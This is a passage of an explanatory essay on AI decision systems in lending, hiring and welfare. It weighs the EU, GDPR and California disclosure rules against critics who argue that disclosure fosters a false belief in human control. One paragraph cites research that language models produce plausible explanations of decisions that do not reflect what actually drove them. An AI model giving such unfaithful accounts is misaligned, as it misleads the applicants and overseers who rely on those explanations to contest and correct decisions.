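# Whether transparency is a sound regulatory goal for AI decision-making systems

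## What transparency rules require, and from whom

An AI decision-making system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation that someone else uses to decide. Banks use such systems on loan applications, employers on job candidates, welfare agencies on benefit claims and courts on bail. Many lawmakers have responded by requiring transparency, which means making information about a system or its decisions available to people outside the team that runs it. Some critics argue that disclosure leads people to believe, wrongly, that humans understand and control these systems. Defenders reply that effective regulation cannot begin without transparency. Others want the law to limit a system's measured results, however it works internally, or to give people more power to challenge a decision. The parties often mean different things by "transparency", because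 the word covers several duties that different organisations owe to different people.

Suppose a lender buys a credit model from a software company. A woman applies for a loan, the model estimates her risk of default to be above the lender's cut-off, and the lender refuses her. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The software company is the developer, and the lender is the deployer because it uses the model to make the decision.

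The law could make the lender tell her only that a model was involved in the decision. It could require a general account of which data the model uses, what it produces, and how the lender turns a score into a yes or a no. It could require an explanation of why the system reached this particular decision, for instance that her debts are high for her income and she started her job only four months ago. Or it could require no disclosure to her and make the lender give its records and error rates to a regulator.

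A lender can disclose what its model weighs, why it refused a particular applicant, or how often it refuses different groups, and it can do any one of these without the others. An applicant who learns that the model weighs income, debts and payment history learns something true of nearly every credit model, but nothing about her own case. Even if she learns the exact reason for her refusal, she still can't tell whether the model refuses too many people like her.

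### Who can use which information

An applicant who is refused credit can act on the reason for the refusal. She can correct a wrong entry in her credit file, pay off a card and reapply, or contest the decision. The system's error rate is of little use to her. A regulator learns little from one person's reasons, but the records of 50,000 decisions can show whether refusals fall more heavily on one group than another. An auditor, someone outside the team that built the system who checks it against stated criteria, may need to run the model itself, which no lender would give applicants.

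The lender's own staff need information too. A loan officer who can overrule a score needs to know what it measures and where it tends to go wrong. The public (in practice, journalists, researchers and campaign groups) can compare deployers only where the law makes the figures public, as New York City's hiring law does with audits of recruitment software.

The timing of disclosure also matters. A notice before the decision lets the applicant go to another lender or ask for a person to decide, but it cannot give reasons for a decision that has not been made. An explanation afterwards can give those reasons, but by then she has been refused the loan, and how much the explanation helps her depends on whether anyone must reopen the case.

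Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would default. The model flags 25 of them as likely defaulters, and the lender refuses all 25. Of those, 15 would have defaulted and 10 would have repaid. The 10 who would have repaid are false positives, and the five defaulters the model missed are false negatives. The false positive rate is 10 out of the 80 who would repay, or 12.5 per cent, and the false negative rate is 5 out of the 20 who would default, or 25 per cent.

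That model is right about 85 applicants in 100. A second model that wrongly flagged five good payers and missed ten defaulters would also be right about 85, but it would refuse half as many good payers. A regulator who sees only the overall accuracy cannot tell the two models apart. In practice, a lender learns which of its borrowers default but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it can only estimate its false positives.

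### Why the systems are opaque in the first place

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine ‘thinks’* (2016) describes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people would not understand the code if they received it. The third comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it has to run to be useful. A credit model may combine hundreds of variables using numbers set by a training process rather than chosen by a person. Its builders can read every one of those numbers and still be unable to explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

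The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A statute or a court order can end secrecy, but an applicant who cannot understand what she receives also needs plain language or an expert to read it for her. Where even experts cannot understand the model, the lender may be unable to give a short and true account, however willing it is. It could switch to a simpler model or use other software to produce an approximate explanation. Such an explanation raises the question of fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the system computed.

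### Transparency as an end and as a means

A law may make transparency a goal for either of two reasons. The first is that people have a claim to know how others decide about them, whether or not the knowledge changes anything. On this view, a lender owes an applicant its reasons as a matter of respect, and it fulfils that duty by giving true ones, even if she can do nothing with them. The second is that disclosure may serve other goals. It may support accountability, which means that an organisation must justify its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. It may also improve safety by revealing faults before they do much harm, or fairness by exposing a model that refuses one group more often than another with the same repayment record.

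Whether a disclosure rule has failed depends on why disclosure is required. Evidence that applicants never read their notices matters little if disclosure is an end in itself, but it counts against a rule meant to achieve something else, such as fair lending. So would evidence that another rule achieves fair lending at lower cost. The statutes treat transparency both ways. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists it among its basic principles, alongside lawfulness and fairness. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires it purely as a means, so that deployers can interpret a system's output and use it properly.

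Outside legislation, transparency became close to a consensus value early on. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines for ethical AI, issued most often by private companies and government agencies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, ahead of justice and fairness in 68, and no principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines presented transparency chiefly as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some cited legal benefits or public trust, and a few linked it to participation and democracy.

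The figure of 73 is good evidence that nearly everyone who wrote guidelines endorsed the word "transparency", but weak evidence that they wanted the same duty. Jobin and her co-authors counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency. The proposed disclosures varied greatly and included source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, who is responsible for it, and even investments in AI. Audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and technical solutions mostly by the private sector. The sample also leaned heavily towards rich countries, with the United States and the United Kingdom supplying more than a third of it.

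### The main duties in December 2026

Three sets of rules come up often in the debate. The GDPR has governed personal data in the EU since May 2018. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 but applies in stages. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring. California's rules on automated decision-making technology implement the state's general privacy statute. The table shows what each would provide in the lender's case, assuming the rules cover it.

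| Duty | From whom, to whom | What it gives | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Lender to applicant | Word that automated decision-making takes place, meaningful information about its logic, and the likely consequences | When the lender collects the data, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Lender to applicant | The same information, plus her own data | On request, before or after the decision | May 2018 |
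| GDPR, Article 22 | Lender to applicant | Human intervention, a chance to put her view, and a way to contest the decision | After the decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to lender | Instructions for use, with the system's capabilities, limits and accuracy | Before the lender uses the system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Lender to applicant | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |
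| California, pre-use notice | Lender to applicant | The purpose, how the system works, and how to opt out or appeal | Before the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| California, right of access | Lender to applicant | The logic as it applied to her, and the outcome | On request, after the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| California, risk assessment | Lender to regulator | A summary each year in which it conducts assessments, and the full report on demand | Assessment before use | 1 January 2026 for new uses; first summaries due 1 April 2028 |

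The GDPR duties apply only in narrow circumstances. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender would usually rely on the contract exception, and would then owe the applicant the safeguards in the table. If a loan officer considers the score but makes the decision themselves, Article 22 does not apply, and it is uncertain whether the lender must still describe the logic. The phrase "meaningful information" is also vague, and European courts have had to work out how much it requires.

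Article 86 of the AI Act has a broader trigger, because it covers decisions that a person takes on the basis of a system's output. Its present force is less clear, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those sections cover the classification of systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems (including Article 13) and the obligations of the companies involved. The law firm Cooley counts credit among the deferred uses and attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards.

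Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose start date remained 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore formally applies, but the rules that would make a credit model high-risk do not yet. A lender would probably raise that objection if an applicant invoked the right today. It could also cite the Act's transitional clause, under which the Act applies to developers and deployers of systems already in service when the high-risk rules start only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs its model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design appears to stay outside both articles indefinitely. Public authorities do not get this exemption, but they have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

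Regulators have somewhat better access to information in law. Under the amended Act, the bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the national market surveillance authority, which must ask the developer or deployer for it where necessary. However, the EU has postponed the duty to draw up most of that documentation.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in "significant decisions", which include the denial of lending services, according to PYMNTS, a payments news outlet. The rules do not cover a lender's system if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who only clicks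 "confirm" does not meet that test. Duties towards applicants begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's AI law. Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to complete a risk assessment before it starts a new use of such technology, and it has until the end of 2027 to assess uses that were already under way.

Many systems may fall outside the rules for another reason. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that the regulations apply only where the underlying privacy statute does. That statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs customer data at financial institutions, so an ordinary borrower who is refused a loan may well get nothing from it, though federal credit law separately entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal. The rules matter more for job applicants, tenants and students.

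Where these rules apply, they are more detailed than the European texts. The notice must name the specific decision, the categories of personal information that affect the output, and what happens to people who opt out. A business can withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, and further exceptions cover some hiring, admission and pay decisions. On request, the business must give enough information for the person to understand how the system turned her data into an output about her, so compliance depends on her understanding as well as on what the business sends. But the business can leave trade secrets, and information that would weaken defences against fraud, out of both the notice and the response. The rules therefore allow some secrecy to remain, although secrecy is the one source of opacity that the law can readily remove.

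The regulator routinely receives only counts of assessments, the categories of data involved, and an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full report within 30 days. That report must describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, but it doesn't have to include error rates. Of the duties in the table, only Article 13 of the AI Act requires accuracy figures, which the software company gives to the lender.

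## The argument that disclosure creates a false belief in human control

A lender might send every notice and file every report that these laws require without employing anybody who can say why its model refused a particular applicant. Some critics think the paperwork then does harm of its own, because applicants, regulators and the public take it as a sign that somebody understands the model and is in charge of it. Their argument has four premises:

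1. Seeing a system is not the same as understanding it.
2. Understanding a system is not the same as being able to change it.
3. Disclosure nevertheless leads people to assume that humans understand the system and can change it.
4. People who assume this ask for less real control.

If seeing a system is not enough to understand it, and understanding it is not enough to control it, then disclosure alone is insufficient. This is the weak version of the argument, and it allows that disclosure may do some good. The strong version, that disclosure makes matters worse, also depends on claims about what people come to believe and what they then stop asking for. Critics have done much less to establish those claims.

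### From government accounts to algorithms

David Heald, a scholar of public finance, described a "transparency illusion" in a 2006 chapter about government. In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, Heald (2022) explains it as the gap between nominal and effective transparency. An organisation is nominally transparent if it appears to comply with the relevant laws and standards, but effectively transparent only if some audience can access, understand and use the information. In Heald's diagram, both rise at first, then nominal transparency keeps rising while effective transparency falls. Organisations learn to report in approved ways, and the volume of material can overwhelm the people it is meant for.

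His example is the British Treasury. Britain scores highly in international rankings of fiscal openness, yet the Treasury persistently wanted to keep public-private partnerships, in which private firms finance public projects, off the government's balance sheet. For more than 25 years it denied this motive and said the partnerships gave better value for money. In May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that the key motive was to keep the liabilities off the books.

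The illusion in this sense is a shortfall in usable information, which need not involve a false belief. If nobody reads the accounts, the shortfall is large even though nobody has been misled by them. The claim that disclosure creates a false belief adds to Heald's idea and needs its own evidence.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) apply the criticism to algorithmic systems. They criticize the habit of equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, which the table sorts by the premise each one supports.

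| Limit | What Ananny and Crawford argue | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing over understanding | People learn how a complex system behaves by interacting with it, and a look inside is a poor substitute | Seeing is not understanding |
| Technical limits | Even the builders may be unable to explain how a system works | Seeing is not understanding |
| Limits of time | Published code and data are a snapshot of a system that keeps changing | Seeing is not understanding |
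| Deliberate occlusion | An organisation can publish so much that readers miss what matters | Seeing is not understanding |
| Disconnection from power | Exposure achieves little if those it shames can ignore it | Understanding is not being able to change |
| Burden on individuals | Each person has to find the information, interpret it and judge its significance | Understanding is not being able to change |
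| Professional boundaries | Experts can make a show of openness to establish their authority | Disclosure suggests control |
| Trust | Little good research confirms that openness creates trust | None; it counts against the claim that disclosure suggests control |
| Harm | Disclosure can threaten privacy and expose vulnerable groups | None |
| False binaries | Debate shrinks to a choice between secrecy and total openness | None |

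None of the ten limitations of transparency that Ananny and Crawford list supports the claim that disclosure leads people to ask for less control. The closest is a warning, taken from Heald, that the public may become more cynical if corruption continues after it is exposed, but a cynical public does not believe that anyone has the problem under control.

### Seeing a system and understanding it

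Ananny and Crawford's best example is Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had total access to the system and still could not say precisely where the problem arose. An outsider with the same files would hardly do better. Disclosures also go out of date. If a lender retrains its model every month, an applicant refused in March who receives the documentation in June may be reading about a different model.

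Explanations of single decisions are supposed to avoid this problem, since the applicant needs to understand only her own case. But Babic and Cohen (2024) argue in the *Minnesota Law Review* that the prevailing methods of explanation often cannot guide people's actions and plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support moral and legal judgements about it. They conclude that the law should not require explainability until it can do these things, and they suspect that it may never do so.

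The premise is much weaker for simple models. Rudin told US senators in a statement, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, that for decisions such as bail and parole, models small enough to fit on an index card predict as well as deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. A judge could check such a model by hand. Where Rudin is right, the opacity results from the deployer's choice of model, and a law could forbid that choice. The title of *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) also suggests that compactness matters.

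Researchers can test the premise in two ways. They can show people a system or an explanation of it and then ask them to predict what the system will do, which separates actual understanding from the feeling of it. They can also measure the explanation's fidelity, or how closely it matches what the system actually does.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the most sceptical position in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people, and that explanations become less comprehensible as they become more accurate.

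He illustrates this with a mortgage model that uses a neural network to weigh 100 facts about an applicant. Listing all 100 with the network's weights would be of little use to the applicant. Naming only the top two would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

Yampolskiy argues that the difficulty is one of principle by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything. There are eight different sequences of three binary digits but only four of two digits, so no method can give each longer sequence its own shorter one. The same holds at any length. If a complete account of a decision is such a sequence, some accounts cannot be shortened without losing information. A system could make only decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy objects that it would then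 sometimes make worse ones.

The counting is correct, but it shows only that some sequences resist compression, not that a given loan refusal is among them. An explanation can also omit many facts and still be right about why the applicant was refused. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores below 600. An applicant's debts and short employment leave her at 500, and the other 98 facts could together add at most 60 points. She would be refused whatever those facts were, so an explanation that mentions only her debts and short employment is accurate. If the other 98 could add 150 points, the same explanation would mislead her. Such limits are hard to calculate in a neural network because the facts interact, but the difficulty varies by model and case.

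Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are both explainable and comprehensible, and that other systems fall along a spectrum. His main concern is superintelligent AI that acts in novel and unrestricted settings, which is very different from a credit model with 100 inputs. He also notes that people are "black boxes" who often make up reasons for their actions afterwards. Complete accuracy is therefore an odd standard for the law to apply to explanations, since it has always accepted reasons from human officials.

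Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot fully control advanced AI. If people can neither understand nor fully control such a system, any disclosure that implies they can is false, however carefully worded. But Yampolskiy also warns that if people get used to accepting answers without explanations, they will not notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative, so he does not conclude that they should stop asking for explanations.

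### Understanding a decision and changing it

An applicant may fully understand why she was refused and still have no way to reverse the decision. Hoepman (2018), in *Transparency is the perfect cover-up (if the sun does not shine)*, calls transparency useless without agency, the ability to address and redress a problem. She may have no legal basis for a challenge, or an appeal may take more effort than winning is worth. Outside experts could help, but there are few of them, and nothing ensures that they will examine the systems that most need scrutiny. In the worst case, only the organisation that made the decision has enough computing power to check it.

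In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the best-known legal statement of the problem, Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", citing Heald's illusion. They observed that in many notorious cases the person affected did not want an explanation. Mario Costeja González, for example, went to court because a Google search for his name brought up an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He wanted the link removed and apparently did not care why the algorithm ranked it so high. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that such cases may not be typical, and that an explanation may well help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare.

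Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, set out three practical objections to a right to an explanation. First, the burden falls on individuals. People in Europe could already ask an organisation for the data it held on them, but this took so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders used the right effectively. Second, bias may be visible only across many cases. If a lender refuses 20 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women with the same repayment record, each woman refused can receive a true and reasonable explanation that doesn't reveal the difference. Thousands of applicants could pool their explanations, but Edwards and Veale think this unlikely without much better legal and technical means of collective action. Third, the remedy often comes too late. Systems that predict reoffending in the United States had discriminated against Black defendants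 for years before the pattern became apparent.

Public agencies often buy their systems from private firms, which creates a further difficulty. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, considers a person denied benefits by an algorithm. An explanation of the refusal may satisfy a formal duty of transparency but omit the sources of the data, the vendor's commercial interests and any bias in the design. Because several organisations made decisions that led to the refusal, the claimant may find no one accountable for it. Smith concludes that lawmakers have treated a problem of power and democratic oversight as a lack of information.

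This premise holds only in some legal settings. A lender's customer who can use Article 22 of the GDPR has a way to contest the decision, and a good explanation may help her win. Researchers could test the premise by checking how many people challenged a decision after disclosure, how many succeeded, and whether the organisation changed the system or only the individual result.

### What people infer from disclosure

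Ananny and Crawford trace the association of openness with control to a long political tradition, and they mention "the feeling that seeing something may lead to control over it". That feeling could come from a logical error. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states that "without transparency, humans cannot control AI", which makes transparency a necessary condition of control. People can easily reverse this and conclude that a lender controls its model because it discloses a good deal about it. Taylor (2007), in *Transparency*, a review of the book that contained Heald's chapter, remarked that merely mentioning the word creates an impression of confidence and stability.

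A lender can give this impression without saying anything false. Suppose its notice correctly says that a loan officer makes the final decision, but the officer follows the model's score in 990 cases out of 1,000. An applicant will probably imagine more human judgement than there was. *Behind the Feed* (2026) suggests a similar effect on social media, where buttons such as "see less" may give users a sense of agency without letting them inspect how the feed responds. *Bonsai* (2025) reports warnings from other researchers that transparency creates a false sense of agency if people cannot act on it.

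These warnings are plausible, but none is based on measurements of what people believe after a disclosure. Some disclosures probably have the opposite effect. An applicant who learns that the lender's model refuses one in eight applicants who would have repaid may well trust it less.

Asking people only how well they themselves understand a system would test just part of the premise. An applicant can find the lender's letter baffling and still assume that someone at the lender understands the model. A better test would be to give the disclosure to only some applicants, then ask all of them how well the lender's staff understand the model and whether those staff could change its decision. The researchers would have to know the true answers, because a belief in human control is false only where that control is missing.

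### Whether reassured people ask for less

The claim that reassured people ask for less control should matter most to regulators, but it has the least support. The best case for it is Edwards and Veale's analogy between explanation rights and privacy consent, which they say has become a formality that validates whatever the company does. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) surveys similar concerns, including that disclosure rules may be easy to adopt without giving consumers real protection. It also cites the legal scholar Zalnieriute on "transparency-washing", which can serve large technology companies by giving an illusion of substantive change. Smith adds that a focus on documentation may lead people to mistake symbolic compliance for proof that an organisation has obeyed the law.

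Only some of this involves a false belief. A legislature may prefer a disclosure rule to a limit on error rates because disclosure is cheaper and companies resist it less, even if every member knows it will achieve little. Evidence that disclosure laws had displaced stronger ones would therefore not be enough to prove the premise. One would also have to show that voters, regulators or legislators lost interest in stronger rules because the disclosures had reassured them.

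The history may also differ between countries. Heald discusses the legal scholar David Pozen's thesis that transparency in the United States has come to serve opponents of regulation, and notes that some conservative judges accept it as a substitute for substantive rules. Heald replies that nobody could seriously argue that transparency has rolled back regulation in the European Union, because it is one of the regulatory tools there.

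Secrecy can also weaken the demand for control. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that an AI system can provide cover for political choices that should be made democratically, and that relatively inscrutable systems are particularly useful for avoiding responsibility. The relevant question is therefore whether disclosure causes more complacency than secrecy does.

### Who holds the weak version and who the strong

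Most of these critics hold the weak version, though their titles and wording sometimes suggest the strong one. Ananny and Crawford say that access to code may be necessary to hold a system accountable but is insufficient. Heald describes himself as a cautious supporter of transparency in general and a strong advocate of it in public finance. Smith does not want to dismiss transparency either. Hoepman calls transparency a perfect cover-up in his title but concludes that a duty to be transparent usually makes decision-makers more diligent.

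Edwards and Veale come closer to the strong version. They write that rights become dangerous if they are too hard to exercise or achieve too little, because people then believe that someone has dealt with the problem when "in fact things are no better". Taken literally, "no better" is the weak version, and the danger comes from what people neglect to do because of that false belief. In the same passage, they say a right to an explanation may be "a good place to start".

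*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) states the strong version of this argument most clearly. It says that transparency measures often have the opposite of their intended effects, and that visibility can create false confidence in systems too complex for people to understand. It cites Ananny and Crawford for this, but their article is conceptual and historical and did not measure anyone's confidence. Even this paper concludes overall only that transparency, as people currently conceive it, is insufficient.

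The strong version of the argument could still be true. Suppose a lender gives no reasons to 1,000 refused applicants, and 30 of them complain. It then begins to send reasons. Of the 30, 12 now assume that somebody has checked their file and don't pursue their complaints, while 20 other applicants spot an error and complain. Complaints rise to 38, so disclosure has increased the pressure on the lender even though it reassured 12 people. If 20 had dropped their complaints and only 12 others had complained, the total would have fallen to 22. A regulator would also want to know which complaints were justified, since a fall does no harm if the people who gave up had no case. The premises don't establish which group is larger, and the answer may vary with how the lender words its reasons.

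### Whether better disclosure would correct the belief

One reply is that the law should require accurate disclosure about human control. The lender could say whether its explanations are approximations and how often its staff overrule the model. Applicants who were told that staff reviewed 9,000 refusals last year and reversed 12 would be unlikely to overestimate human control. Such disclosure is close to what Heald means by effective transparency, and it would be easiest with the very simple models that Rudin recommends.

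*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that brief disclaimers such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protect providers from liability more than they help users, and that they invite trust while disclaiming responsibility. But these disclaimers do not tell users how often the system is wrong or about what, so their weakness is poor evidence that a notice giving the number of reversals would also fail.

A more serious problem is that the lender writes the notice and benefits if the reader feels reassured. Hoepman compares the result to a house of mirrors, which is made of glass but is not transparent, because the lender can describe its process in terms that are hard to find, follow or compare, and may do so even when trying to be honest. Language models make fluent explanations easy to produce, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that they can produce plausible ones that do not reflect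 what drove the decision. A system that denies a benefit claim might cite factors that made no difference, or evidence that is not in the file. The article adds that such errors have become less common and should be compared with those of human officials. Still, clearer writing makes a false explanation more persuasive, so a rule that demands only clarity could strengthen the false belief it is meant to correct. Someone other than the lender would have to check the explanation against the model.

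Where the correction works, it removes the false belief and, with it, the main support for the strong version of the argument. The applicant now knows that staff reverse about one refusal in 750, but she can do little with that knowledge unless she has a right of appeal. *Behind the Feed* calls disclosure without a clear route to report or appeal "thin accountability". However, if the lender has to publish the figure, journalists and legislators can ask why its staff reverse so few refusals.

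## The defence of transparency as a necessary first step

Most defenders of transparency agree that disclosure alone is not enough, but they argue that effective regulation cannot begin without it. One practical argument is that nobody can detect a harm, trace it to an organisation or punish it without information. Another is that decision-makers owe people this information, because people need to know how others decide about them in order to plan their lives and speak up for themselves. This second argument would hold even if a system never made a mistake.

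### Harm that nobody can see

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made the practical argument widely known in his book *The Black Box Society* (2015). He restates it in *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025) with an invented borrower, Alice. Her lender has trained its models on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visit, the food they buy and their arrests. It can find only 450 of these facts for Alice, so it fills in the other 50 from people in its training data who live within ten miles of her. Four of its five models predict that she will pay on time, and one predicts that she will default. The lender's policy is to restrict a person's credit if even one model predicts they will default, so it refuses her.

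Alice might reasonably object to the borrowed facts, to the use of arrest records, or to a policy that lets one bad prediction outweigh four good ones. If the lender tells her only that it refused her, she can't raise any of these objections. A copy of her data might reveal the first two problems, but only an explanation of how the lender used the data would reveal the policy. Pasquale therefore treats the right to access data and the right to an explanation as distinct.

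Errors are common where somebody has been able to check for them. Pasquale recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission examined a large sample of credit reports in the early 2010s and found errors in at least 20 per cent of them. Corrections by the credit bureaus changed the credit scores of slightly more than one consumer in ten, and about one in 20 had a maximum change of more than 25 points. These figures are old and cover only credit files. Pasquale says nobody can accurately estimate how much other commercial data is wrong, because companies keep most of it secret.

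American agencies must usually give people notice and a hearing before taking away a benefit. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation can make both worthless, since a claimant cannot rebut a finding if nobody can tell her which facts and rules produced it. Citron proposed that agencies build audit trails into their systems to record the basis of each decision.

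The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when people cannot find out the basis for a decision about them. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, describe how an algorithm used by the tax authorities disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

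A duty to disclose can also lead companies to create records. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that the GDPR works against "incentivized ignorance", because a company that must tell people how it makes decisions has to create and keep adequate records. This benefit does not depend on whether applicants read the notices.

Busuioc and her co-authors regard providing information as only the first phase of accountability. In the later phases, a court, regulator or parliament questions the organisation and acts on its answers. If nothing happens after disclosure, they blame those later phases. They likewise reply to Ananny and Crawford that transparency was never meant to control a system by itself. This is fair as a point about definitions, but it makes the defence hard to refute, since anyone can excuse a useless disclosure rule by blaming a weak regulator. A legislature that knows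 its regulator is weak still has to decide whether the rule is worth having.

### Access to the system and its records

Busuioc and her co-authors share much of the critics' dissatisfaction with existing rules. They think lawmakers have narrowed transparency to explanations whose content the discloser chooses. They contrast this with direct access, where outsiders examine the documents, data or code themselves. The European Central Bank, for example, kept control over what the public saw. It resisted releasing raw information and said in its annual reports that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it.

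Explanation software gives a developer similar control. It typically describes a secret model with a second, simpler one, and the same company usually provides both. Different techniques, or the same technique used by different developers, can identify different factors as crucial to the same decision. A lender could therefore choose an explanation that mentions an applicant's short employment over one that mentions her postcode.

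Busuioc and colleagues found this preference for explanation throughout the draft of the EU's AI Act. Developers could satisfy Article 13 with instructions and statistics that revealed little about how a model worked. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, could obtain training data and sometimes source code, but confidentiality rules limited what they could pass on. The authorities also relied heavily on developers to report faults, and people harmed by a system had no way to complain to them.

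The final Act partly answers the objection that the draft neglected decision subjects. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 86, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, entitles decision subjects to an explanation from the deployer. But the deployer still writes that explanation and chooses what to include.

Busuioc and her co-authors propose giving independent supervisors, and in some cases the public, access to the system and its records. They want public authorities to buy models outright, build their own, or make vendors give up secrecy as a condition of sale. They also want authorities to prefer models that people can interpret and, where an opaque model is unavoidable, to use it with safeguards such as publication of its source code. Companies object that this would expose trade secrets and help people game the system,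 though Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that the risk of gaming justifies less secrecy than companies claim.

Giving regulators direct access to an organisation's records would answer part of the false-belief argument, which is most convincing when an organisation describes itself. Suppose a lender tells applicants that a loan officer reviews every refusal. An applicant may assume the review is careful. A regulator with the lender's logs would not have to rely on the lender's wording, and might find that officers spent nine seconds on a typical file and hardly ever reversed a refusal.

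Greater access would not fully answer the objection. Google's engineers had complete access to the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and they still could not say precisely what had gone wrong. Busuioc and her co-authors reply that journalists, researchers and regulators can use material that ordinary people cannot follow. That is more convincing for finding patterns across thousands of decisions than for explaining why a neural network refused one applicant. Applicants would still see only the notice. If they hear that a regulator can inspect the logs, they may assume that it does. Busuioc and her co-authors themselves expect the authorities to lack staff and expertise, so applicants might end up with a false belief about the regulator instead of the lender.

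### What decision-makers owe people

If an audit found the lender's model accurate and fair, the practical argument would be much less urgent, but an applicant might still have a complaint. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a system, GOV-1, that fills every government job using a questionnaire. It chooses better than any team of people or rival software, the public trusts it, and rejected applicants can have a non-AI system reconsider them. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, go on an exchange or stay in the student union.

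Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine an applicant's autonomy, her ability to shape her life according to her own goals, even if the system is reliable and fair. The applicant needs to know which changes in her qualifications would reliably change the result, but she doesn't need the code. It would help her to know, for instance, that the system almost never selects people without a degree. Vaassen claims only that autonomy depends on transparency, not that transparency is valuable in itself.

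This argument fits existing law badly. The student needs the information years before she applies, but the GDPR requires notice when an organisation collects her data, and Article 86 provides an explanation after the decision. Published criteria would serve her better, but Vaassen acknowledges that they have drawbacks. If GOV-1 rewards membership of a debating club, students may join just for the credit, which would make membership weaker evidence of their skills. Publication could also widen the advantage of applicants who can afford whatever the system rewards.

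Vredenburgh (2022) makes a broader argument in *The Right to Explanation*. She treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion, justified only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes tolerable burdens. She argues that a right to explanation protects people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which involves influencing the rules that govern them, adapting their behaviour to those rules and contesting mistakes. She thinks this interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, whether or not those institutions use AI. Her first example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of.

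One objection is that evidence of wrongdoing would serve people just as well as an explanation, and would cost less. Kyle Behm, an American diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Nobody explained the rejections, but his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the responsible federal agency. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not see why the score mattered, so they need to know why the employer considers the test relevant to the job.

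She would require decision-makers to give the rules in general terms, the main reasons for them, and general information about what helps people meet them, but not a detailed account of what a model computed in each case. They would also have to provide free experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. Her example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the rest of the year would appear to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no income and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own file.

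### Whether there is a general right to an explanation

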